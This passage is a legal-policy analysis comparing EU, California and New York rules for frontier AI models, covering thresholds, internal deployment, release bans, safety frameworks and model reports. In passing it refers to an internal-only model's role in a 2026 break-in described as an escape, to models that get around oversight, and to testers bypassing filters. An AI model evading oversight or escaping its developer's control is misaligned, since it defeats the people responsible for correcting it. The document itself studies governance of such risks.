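There is no official sign so far of a designation under the AI Act or a successful rebuttal. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) mentions neither, and nor does the Commission's explanation of the new enforcement powers. The AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since August 2025, but the explanation does not describe individual cases.

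Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither announcement mentions such a list. Even a complete list would not identify successful rebuttals, because it would omit any model that the Commission had released from the category.

In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" after passing 45 million monthly users in the EU. That designation concerns duties such as removing illegal content and has no bearing on whether the underlying model has systemic risk.

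### No rebuttal in California or New York

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no procedure like Article 52. If a company uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a language model that scores well below models already on sale, it is still a frontier developer. It cannot apply for an exemption, however strong its evidence that the model is harmless. State officials also cannot designate a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model, even if it gives real help with building a weapon.

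A developer can still dispute the definitions. Both laws cover only foundation models, which California defines as models with broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks. The developer of a very large weather model could therefore argue that it is not a foundation model. A developer can also argue about which operations count toward the threshold, and neither argument depends on how dangerous the model is.

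Evidence that a model is harmless is useful only once the law applies, when a large frontier developer can include it in the risk assessment that it has to summarise for the public. The company with the poor language model would still have to write an assessment, though it would be easy to write.

### Models that never leave the company

Chapter V applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. If only its own staff use a model, a company can argue that it has not supplied the model to anyone.

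The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 made this argument more important. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, and argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

According to the European Commission, a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers to ban would probably meet that test.

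The EU AI Act has exclusions for research. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes two of them in its guide *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", and Article 2(8) excludes such models from the Act's scope. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering internal use, and tests them against Article 2(8) and a separate exception for scientific research.

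The hardest case is a model that does AI research inside the company that built it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls autonomous AI research one of the most consequential uses a provider can make of an internal model. If the model writes much of the code for the company's next product, the company may be using it for a process essential to that product. The company could reply that building the next product is the kind of development that the Act excludes.

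The words "before they are placed on the market" fit a prototype being prepared for release better than a model that staff use every day and the company never intends to sell. This supports applying the law to long-term internal use, though only the Court of Justice can settle the question. An escape like the one in July is a weaker reason to apply the law, because a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to the market.

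A company has fewer grounds to argue that the law does not apply to a model it releases. The Commission counts the model's life from the start of the large pre-training run and expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that life. In California and New York, the definition of a frontier developer depends on training, so keeping a model in-house does not take the company out of scope.

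### New York's territorial limit

New York restricts its act to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A company that offers a model to the public over the internet will find it hard to rely on this limit, since New Yorkers can use the model. The limit matters more for internal models. A laboratory that trains a model in Texas and lets only its staff there use it could argue that the act does not cover the model. That argument weakens if engineers in a New York office helped build the model or work with it. It is less clear whether the act applies if the only link to New York is a data centre. SB 53's definitions have no equivalent clause.

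### Certainty against accuracy

With a conclusive threshold, a company can tell from its own plans whether the law will apply, and the regulator has no discretion that lobbying could influence. A company also gains nothing by testing its model carelessly, because weak results cannot exempt it. The EU's procedure provides less certainty. DLA Piper describes the criteria for rebuttal as "qualitative and discretionary" and says that the Commission keeps broad leeway in deciding which models count as the most advanced.

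The gain in accuracy is limited because the EU test measures a model's rank against other models. Suppose a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon and is among the most advanced when its provider notifies the Commission. Two years later, another company trains a model with the same ability, but by then the most advanced models are far more capable. The second company can reasonably argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, even though the model could do as much harm as the first.

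Covering a harmless model also burdens the developer less in California and New York, where the duties are mostly to publish and report, than in the EU, where the provider must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks. That makes the lack of a rebuttal easier to defend in the two states. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and neither state can correct it without new legislation. A state could add a power to designate models below 10^26 while keeping the threshold conclusive for models above it. Companies under the threshold would lose some certainty, but if the duties began only on designation, as they do under Annex XIII, no company would owe them without notice.

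## How safe a model must be once the line is crossed

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that was too dangerous, but neither is in force. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The EU AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks but sets no risk level at which they must stop developing or releasing a model. Providers that follow its Code of Practice must stop when a model fails criteria they set themselves.

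| Measure | Ban on unsafe release | Safeguards | Who sets the acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, at "unreasonable risk" | Cybersecurity, full shutdown and whatever else reasonable care requires | The developer, then a court |
| RAISE as first passed | Yes, at "unreasonable risk" | "Appropriate safeguards" | The developer, then a court |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE | None | Those in the developer's own framework | The developer |
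| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None stated | Reduction of systemic risks, adequate cybersecurity | The provider, then the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the model fails the provider's criteria | Safety measures that withstand attack, listed security measures or equivalents | The provider, which must justify its criteria to the Commission |

### Reasonable care under SB 1047

Reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide favourable to the bill, points out that everyone already owes this care under tort law and may have to pay for foreseeable harm if they fail to take it. SB 1047 would have written the standard into statute for covered models and added specific duties.

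The guide defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. This is circular, but courts usually interpret such terms by weighing the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of preventing it. Suppose a better filter costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million cyberattack from 3% to 1%. It reduces expected damage by $10 million, so a developer that leaves it out has a poor defence. If the filter lowers the chance only to 2.5%, it reduces expected damage by $2.5 million, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. Nobody can measure these percentages well for a frontier model, so the parties would probably have argued mainly about them.

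Under California's bill, a developer had to protect a model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification before starting to train it. The protections had to suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, such as state-backed hackers. The bill did not list the required protections, but a company that planned only for ordinary criminals would have struggled to show that it had done enough.

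The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. It had to describe in advance when it would do this and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power company that relied on the model. A developer that had published the model's weights did not have to be able to stop other people's copies. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

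Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the model. It could still sell a model with dangerous capabilities, because the ban applied only if the risk was unreasonable. For example, a model that could write effective attack code might have been acceptable if the developer sold it only to vetted security firms, but not if the developer published the weights.

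The ban also covered the developer's own use of a model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A developer could therefore have kept testing a model it judged too dangerous to release, but could not have used it to write code for its products.

The definition of critical harm narrowed the ban by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled. According to the guide, judges would probably ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer.

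### How a court would have judged the developer

No official would have had to approve a model before release, unlike in Britain's offshore regime, where the regulator had to accept a safety case. The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court would have examined that judgement only if the Attorney General sued. The Attorney General could have sued for an injunction before a disaster happened.

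To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered four factors, which the bill called "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models;
4. how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

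Suppose one company promises a month of tests for biological risk but cuts them to a week to meet a launch date. It does badly on the second factor because it broke its own protocol. Another company promises an afternoon of tests and carries them out as promised, but it does badly on the other three factors if its rivals test for weeks.

The comparison with rivals could have raised standards, since each improvement by one developer would have made the others' protocols look worse. It could also have protected a careless industry, because a developer could point out that its rivals were just as lax. The words "not conclusive" limited that defence. American courts have long treated industry custom in a similar way. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though few tug owners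 then supplied them.

The court would have had good evidence, because developers had to keep records of their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The state's experts could have rerun a test with better prompts and shown what the developer had missed. The developer could have replied that nobody knew of those prompts at the time of release. If true, that would have been a strong defence, because courts judge negligence by what a careful person could have known at the time.

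The bill applied the four factors to reasonable care but not to the ban on release. A developer that followed an excellent protocol could in principle still have broken the ban if a court found the remaining risk unreasonable. The same evidence would probably have mattered to both requirements, since a risk is harder to justify when a cheap precaution would have reduced it.

Developers would have had some guidance on what a court would expect. They would have had to consider industry best practices and advice from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. California's Government Operations Agency would also have had to issue annual guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, starting by 2027.

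### The release ban that New York removed

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), bill S6953-B, a large developer could not deploy its model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

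The bill also required the developer to implement "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk before deploying a model. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill did not require a shutdown capability or list factors for a court to consider.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban first among the differences between the New York bill and SB 53 and labels it "strict liability". Strict liability normally means that a defendant is liable however careful it was. The label partly fits because the ban concerned the risk itself rather than the developer's conduct. But a court would still have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, and the developer's precautions would have been relevant to that decision.

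The bill also had a restrictive test for harm that another person inflicted using the model. Such harm counted as the developer's only if:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

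The 2026 rewrite removed the ban and the duty to implement safeguards. The New York State Legislature's new article deals mainly with publication, reporting and registration. It does forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. This rule applies regardless of how dangerous the model is.

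The rewrite also dropped the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" tests (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). New York therefore now defines the harm that developers must consider more broadly, but has no rule against releasing a model that is likely to cause it. The legislature's findings mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but only as one of the things collective safety depends on.

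### SB 53 and the developer's own standard

SB 53 has the same words about due care in its findings. Its main requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, including reducing catastrophic risks and protecting unreleased weights, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. New York's wording is slightly stronger, since the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, but neither state requires any particular safeguard.

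The definition of catastrophic risk specifies how much harm a developer must consider, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident, but it does not limit how likely that harm can be either. One developer could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of such harm each year and another only 1 in 100,000. Both could comply with SB 53 if they followed their frameworks and described the risks honestly.

SB 53 mainly enforces the second of SB 1047's four factors, whether the developer followed its own protocol. A company that promised a month of tests and stopped after a week would break the law, while one that promised an afternoon of tests and ran them would probably comply. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer modest promises, though customers, investors and journalists may criticise a weak framework once it is public.

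The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could state, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it thinks them unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. SB 53 requires it to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change, but nobody has to approve them.

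The group adds that a company has no duty under SB 53 to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on sale. That is true of the statute itself, but if the company's framework commits it to act on such a discovery, it must act or change the framework. The original RAISE Act did not depend on the company's promises in this way, which is why the group presented it as a better example.

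General law fills part of the gap. A developer in California still has an ordinary duty to take reasonable care, and the state's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in rests on public nuisance and business-practice law. A court in such a case could use a company's published framework as evidence of what the company considered careful. But negligence claims normally require someone to have suffered harm, while SB 1047's ban would have applied before any harm occurred.

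### What Article 55 requires

INNOQ's *Article 55* summarises the four duties that this article of the EU AI Act places on providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model using standardised protocols, including tests in which specialists try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

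The duty to reduce risks goes beyond anything in SB 53, because it applies whatever the provider has promised. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice. Article 55 also does not expressly ban release. A provider that could not reduce a severe risk enough would presumably have to hold the model back, but the article does not define "enough".

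Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for deciding how safe a model must be. The provider defines risk tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do. One tier, for example, could be the ability to guide someone with a basic science degree through making a known pathogen. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The provider must also explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

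The provider then compares the model with the tiers and adds a safety margin, which has to allow for:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to draw out everything the model could do;
- safeguards that might fail, for example because users find a way around them.

A provider that has signed the code may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures and repeat the assessment before continuing. As necessary, it must restrict access, withhold the model or withdraw it from the market. Because the rule covers development, it could require a company to pause a training run.

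The code does not set an acceptable probability of disaster, but it does prevent a provider from writing the kind of empty policy that worries Americans for Responsible Innovation. The provider's safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and it will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art. It must also give the AI Office a detailed justification for going ahead, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is closer to a safety case than anything in the American laws.

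The code lets a provider choose which attackers its security must defend against, but these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. SB 1047 was stricter about the most capable attackers. The code lists security measures, which a provider may replace with others that achieve the same aims. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

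### Signing the code or showing another way

Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and a provider that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" (the article's text, from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*).

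The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. This gives signatories less protection than a harmonised standard would. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could find that a signatory had followed every step but still not reduced a risk enough.

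All the signatories accepted Commitment 4, including xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company outside the code compare its own measures with the code's and explain the differences. It also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information than a signatory. The code is therefore likely to influence what the Commission expects even from companies that reject it. A company might persuade the Commission that it can control a risk without capability tiers, but it would have to do so without an agreed procedure.

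The Commission can demand information, access to models and even a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can therefore challenge a provider's view of acceptable risk whether or not the provider has signed the code.

### A model that might help build a biological weapon

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model above all the compute and cost thresholds. Before release, it asks 60 people without specialist training to plan how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Thirty can use the model, and the other 30 can use only the internet. Experts judge that 9 people in the first group produce a workable plan, compared with 5 in the second.

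The model appears to raise the success rate by 13 percentage points, from 17% to 30%. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +34 points. The model may not help at all, or it may triple a novice's chances. The company has a filter that blocks most dangerous requests, but its testers have sometimes got past it. Such doubts are realistic. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in November 2025 that several companies had warned that year about the risk of their models enabling biological threats.

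**SB 1047.** The company could not confidently have concluded that the model was incapable of enabling a critical harm. It would have had to take reasonable care over safeguards and then decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. The bill did not demand proof of safety, but the company would have had trouble showing that it had investigated rigorously if it had not run a larger trial. Repeating the trial with 300 people in each group would narrow the interval to about 7 points either side of the result, at a small cost next to a training run of more than $100 million. The company might have justified offering the model on its own website with a stronger filter and close monitoring. Publishing the weights would have been much harder to defend, because users could remove the safeguards.

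Under the original RAISE Act, the company would have faced the same question about unreasonable risk, but with a better defence. Harm done by a terrorist using the model would have counted only if the terrorist's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence of the company's activities. The company could have argued that an attack by one user among millions was possible but not probable. New York's ban might therefore have been least effective against terrorist use, the case people most often cite to justify such bans.

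**SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.** Both laws list expert-level help with a biological weapon first in their definitions of catastrophic risk. Whether the company may release the model depends on its framework. If it has promised not to release a model until tests rule out such help, it must withhold this model or change the promise. If it has promised only to test the model and apply a filter, it may release the model the same day. In either case, it must publish a summary of the assessment and its results. It could not safely state that the tests had found no added risk, since both laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

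The EU's code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those for which a provider must define capability tiers. Suppose the company has set a tier at a 20-point gain for novices. The measured gain of 13 points is below the tier, but the interval extends well above it and the safety margin has to allow for weak tests, so the company would find it hard to justify treating the tier as not reached. It would then have to apply the safeguards it had planned for that tier and reassess the risk before release. If it had set the tier at 50 points, it could have released the model without those safeguards, provided it could defend that figure to the AI Office.

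A company that had not signed the code would have no tier to apply. It would still have to assess and reduce the risk under Article 55, and the Commission could ask why a trial of 60 people was enough.

### For and against open standards

All of these texts leave the choice of tests and safeguards mostly to the developer. The main argument for this is that nobody yet knows the best methods. The code's introduction calls the search for effective ways to make these models safe "an evolving challenge". If California had fixed one biology test in law in 2024, developers might have trained their models to do well on it, and the legislature would have had to pass another bill to replace it. A general duty can cover risks and safeguards that nobody had thought of when the law passed.

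Open standards also suit a wider range of products. A filter can protect a model that runs on the company's own computers but does little for one whose weights are public. A law that required filters would make some developers do work with little benefit and might distract them from better measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

Some in the industry also object that open standards leave developers unsure what they must do. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance, an industry group, argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products. The group predicted that the original RAISE Act would curb open-source development and keep advanced models out of New York. Hochul similarly complained that the bill lacked specificity. The objection is strongest for published weights, which the developer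 can no longer control, and weaker for dangers the developer has already found in its own tests. New York responded by removing the obligation altogether rather than specifying how safe a model must be.

The main argument against open standards is that they leave a company to judge its own product when delay may lose it customers and help its rivals. Two companies could get the same result from the trial of 60 people, and one could release its model while the other held back. In both cases the public would bear the risk without a say in how much was acceptable. The California report on frontier AI policy, which Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification.

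Uncertain science is a good reason to let developers choose their methods, but a weaker reason to let them choose how much risk the public should bear. Better tests could show how likely an attack is, but not what likelihood is acceptable. SB 1047 partly separated these decisions. The guide to the bill stressed that developers could decide how to prevent critical harm, but a court could have overruled their judgment about whether the remaining risk was reasonable. The court would have had no numerical limit to apply either, and the first developers sued would have borne the cost of finding out what the standard meant.

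Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to be able to turn the best industry practices into minimum safety measures. The EU already allows for more specific rules, because harmonised standards can eventually replace the code. SB 53's annual review covers only the definitions of who and what the law applies to, so California would need a new statute to set a minimum level of safety.

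## What the developer must write and publish

The frontier laws rely on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy on how the developer finds and reduces severe risks across all its frontier models. A model report covers a single model, and the developer publishes it around the time of that model's release. With both, outsiders can compare what the developer promised to do about severe risks with what it reports doing for a particular model.

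Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. The idea dates from 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature called frameworks "an industry best practice" but found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, lists a regularly updated framework as one of four measures that recur in American and foreign frontier laws.

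### The ten subjects in SB 53

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover ten subjects, and the amended RAISE Act requires the same ten. The table lists each subject with the choices the law leaves to the developer, in the order of the bill's text as archived by AGORA.

| Subject the law fixes | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards and industry best practices | Which of them to adopt, and how fully |
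| 2. Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Which abilities count, how to test for them and whether to set several tiers |
| 3. Mitigations based on the test results | Which safeguards follow from which result |
| 4. Review of assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Who reviews them, and what counts as adequate |
| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Which outsiders, at what stage and with what access |
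| 6. Updates to the framework | What triggers an update, and when a modified model needs a new report |
| 7. Cybersecurity for unreleased model weights | Which attackers to defend against, and how |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | How to detect them and respond |
| 9. Internal governance | Who is responsible for carrying out the framework |
| 10. Catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Which internal uses to assess, and how to manage the risk |

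The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reads the law as requiring a company to explain why it believes its safeguards are adequate. But the wording of the fourth subject only requires a company to describe how it approaches "reviewing" their adequacy, which it could arguably do by naming the committee that holds the review. On an equally literal reading, a company could cover the fifth subject by saying that it does not use outside evaluators.

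The sixth subject also affects the model reports, because the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Suppose a developer updates a model every month, and each update makes it slightly better at finding software flaws. The developer may never find a substantial change if it compares each version with the one before. If it instead compares each version with the last one it reported on, the small gains add up and it will eventually have to publish a new report. SB 53 allows either method, provided the developer describes it in the framework.

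Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. The law requires an update only "as appropriate", so a company can review its framework without changing it.

### How precise the framework must be

The New York State Legislature's wording ("in detail" and "handles") is more demanding than California's ("approaches"), but SB 1047 was stricter than both. Under SB 1047, the developer had to state its own requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to readily tell whether it had followed them.

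A company that uses outside biologists to test its models might write any of these sentences:

- "We consult external experts where appropriate."
- "External biologists test each new model for weapons risks. Our head of safety selects them and reviews their findings before release."
- "Before each release, at least three external biologists test the model for ten working days, and the head of safety signs their report."

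The sentence about consulting experts "where appropriate" describes an approach, so it might be enough in California. The sentence about the head of safety is closer to what New York requires. Only the sentence with numbers would clearly have met SB 1047's standard, because an auditor could check it against contracts, access records and a signature. An auditor could not show that a company had broken the "where appropriate" promise, because a company that consulted nobody could say that consultation had not been appropriate.

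No court has yet decided how much detail New York's wording requires. A company that operates in both states will probably want a single document, so New York's stricter wording could make the company's California document more detailed too once RAISE takes effect in January 2027.

SB 1047 would also have specified more of the protocol's content than SB 53 does of the framework's. It would have required each protocol to include a testing procedure and to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications of the model, such as fine-tuning by a customer. The developer would also have had to make senior staff responsible for compliance and set out how it could change the protocol. The protections would have had to be good enough that carrying them out amounted to taking reasonable care. A company that candidly described a weak approach could therefore have failed SB 1047's requirements for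 a protocol, though it could meet SB 53's requirements for a framework.

The EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory that has a model with systemic risk to write a framework. According to METR's (2026) comparison of the laws, the framework must explain how the provider will assess and reduce systemic risks, how it decides whether they are acceptable and who in the company is responsible for them. The provider must give the framework to the AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

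The same public document can therefore have a different status in California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework under California's SB 53, but for the EU, OpenAI describes it as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework.

### Reports on individual models

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act call the model report a transparency report. Every frontier developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give:

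- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

An ordinary product page would contain most of these items, and none of them concerns how dangerous the model is. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to add anything else. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

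Deployment means making a model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so a company can send it to independent testers before publishing anything.

SB 1047 would not have required an equivalent public report on each model. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of its protocol. It would also have had to keep its detailed test records, without publishing them, for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. Each year, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement to the Attorney General assessing the critical harms the model could cause and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them.

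A provider that follows the EU's code must send the AI Office a model report before placing a model on the market. According to METR, the report covers the model's design, abilities and intended operation; the provider's work to identify and reduce systemic risks; the part independent evaluators played; and the provider's justification for considering the risks acceptable. As with the framework, the public may get only a summary.

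| Document | What it contains about risk | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 test records | Tests and results, in enough detail to repeat them | The developer keeps them |
| SB 1047 annual statement | Possible critical harms, and the risk that the protocol is not enough | The Attorney General |
| Transparency report, frontier developer below the revenue threshold | Nothing | The public |
| Transparency report, large frontier developer | Summaries of assessments and results | The public |
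| Code of Practice model report | The assessment, the safeguards and why the remaining risk is acceptable | The AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary |

In the earlier example of a biology trial with 60 participants, the model appeared to raise the success rate by 13 percentage points. Under SB 53, a large developer could write that it ran a trial with novices, that the model gave them a modest advantage, and that the result was below its threshold. The developer might not have to state how many people took part, but leaving that out could make the summary misleading if readers would take the result as firm.

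To meet SB 1047's standard, the company would have needed to record how it recruited the participants, which pathogen and tasks it gave them, how long they had and how the experts graded their plans. With those records, another team could have repeated the trial with more people. The Code requires the company to explain why it may release the model despite a possible gain of 34 percentage points, the top of the confidence interval.

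The Code also requires developers to keep the report current. Suppose somebody publishes a simple way around the model's filter six months after release. OpenAI's framework commits it to updating a model report if the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. It also commits to considering an update every six months for its most capable models. Under SB 53, the company owes no new report after such a discovery unless it substantially modifies the model, although its earlier statements may no longer be safe to repeat.

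### What is missing from a safety case

The Code's model report is the closest of these documents to a safety case, because the provider must argue for a conclusion about risk as well as report results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that safety cases for frontier models typically use one of three arguments. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions. Each argument needs different evidence. For example, a low score on a biology test supports a claim that the model lacks an ability, but it does not show that a filter works.

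A transparency report under SB 53 can present evidence that a model is safe without explaining how the evidence supports that conclusion. A company might list test results and describe its filters without saying which of them led it to consider the model safe. If someone later gets past the filters, readers won't know how much of the company's confidence depended on them. The Code reduces this problem by requiring the company to give a justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

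The report the Code requires still lacks parts of a full safety case. The provider does not have to divide its justification into separate claims and link each one to its evidence, so the AI Office may have to work out the structure itself. The provider also sets the acceptable-risk criteria that its justification must meet. It only has to submit the report before release, whereas Britain's offshore operators had to wait for the regulator to accept their safety cases.

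Under SB 1047, a developer would have written much of the same material in separate documents. The requirement to assess how the protocol might fall short was unusual among the American texts because a senior officer would have had to put the weaknesses of the developer's precautions in writing. But the bill would not have required the developer to combine its protocol, test records and annual statement into one argument about a particular model.

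### System cards and redactions

Many companies already publish a system card with each new model, a long technical document on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a developer that includes the required information in a system card does not have to publish a separate transparency report. This rule avoids duplicate paperwork and gives companies a reason to keep publishing the fuller document. It also makes compliance harder to check, because neither law requires an index showing where each item is. A reader may have to search 200 pages to find out whether the company says how far outside evaluators were involved.

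Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. For example, a company could remove a pathogen's name from a test description and explain that it did so for public safety.

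A large developer must explain only its redactions, and its transparency report consists mostly of summaries. A company that blacks out a paragraph about a failed safeguard test therefore has to give a reason, but it can write a shorter summary that never mentions the test without explaining the omission. The main limit on such omissions is the ban on materially misleading statements.

SB 1047 gave the state better access to redacted text than SB 53 does. It allowed redactions for public safety, trade secrets and information that was confidential under other laws, but the Attorney General could ask for the full protocol at any time. SB 53's redaction rules have no such clause, so an official who wanted the missing text would need to rely on general investigative powers. In the EU, the AI Office receives the provider's report itself, and the redactions affect only the published summary.

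### Models in internal use

A company that uses a frontier model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report on it, because it has not made the model available to a third party. OpenAI, for example, can use the internal-only model involved in the Hugging Face break-in without publishing any report on it.

Every three months, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a large frontier developer to send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

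The word "any" leaves some doubt about how much a developer must do. A developer that made no assessment during the quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. The state could reply that the developer must describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks, and must follow that framework. This reply is stronger if the developer has committed to regular assessments than if it has promised to assess internal models only when it sees a need.

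California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule and tell the state in writing, while in New York the office must agree to the schedule. If a company whose models improve quickly files only once a year, it could develop a model, use it to do most of its programming and replace it with a stronger one before the state receives a summary.

Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests and limit which officials may see them. New York's exemption refers to the section on published documents, apparently by mistake, because the duty to file the summaries is in the section on reporting. California's exemption cites the provision that contains the duty, so the error probably arose when New York rearranged the text it borrowed.

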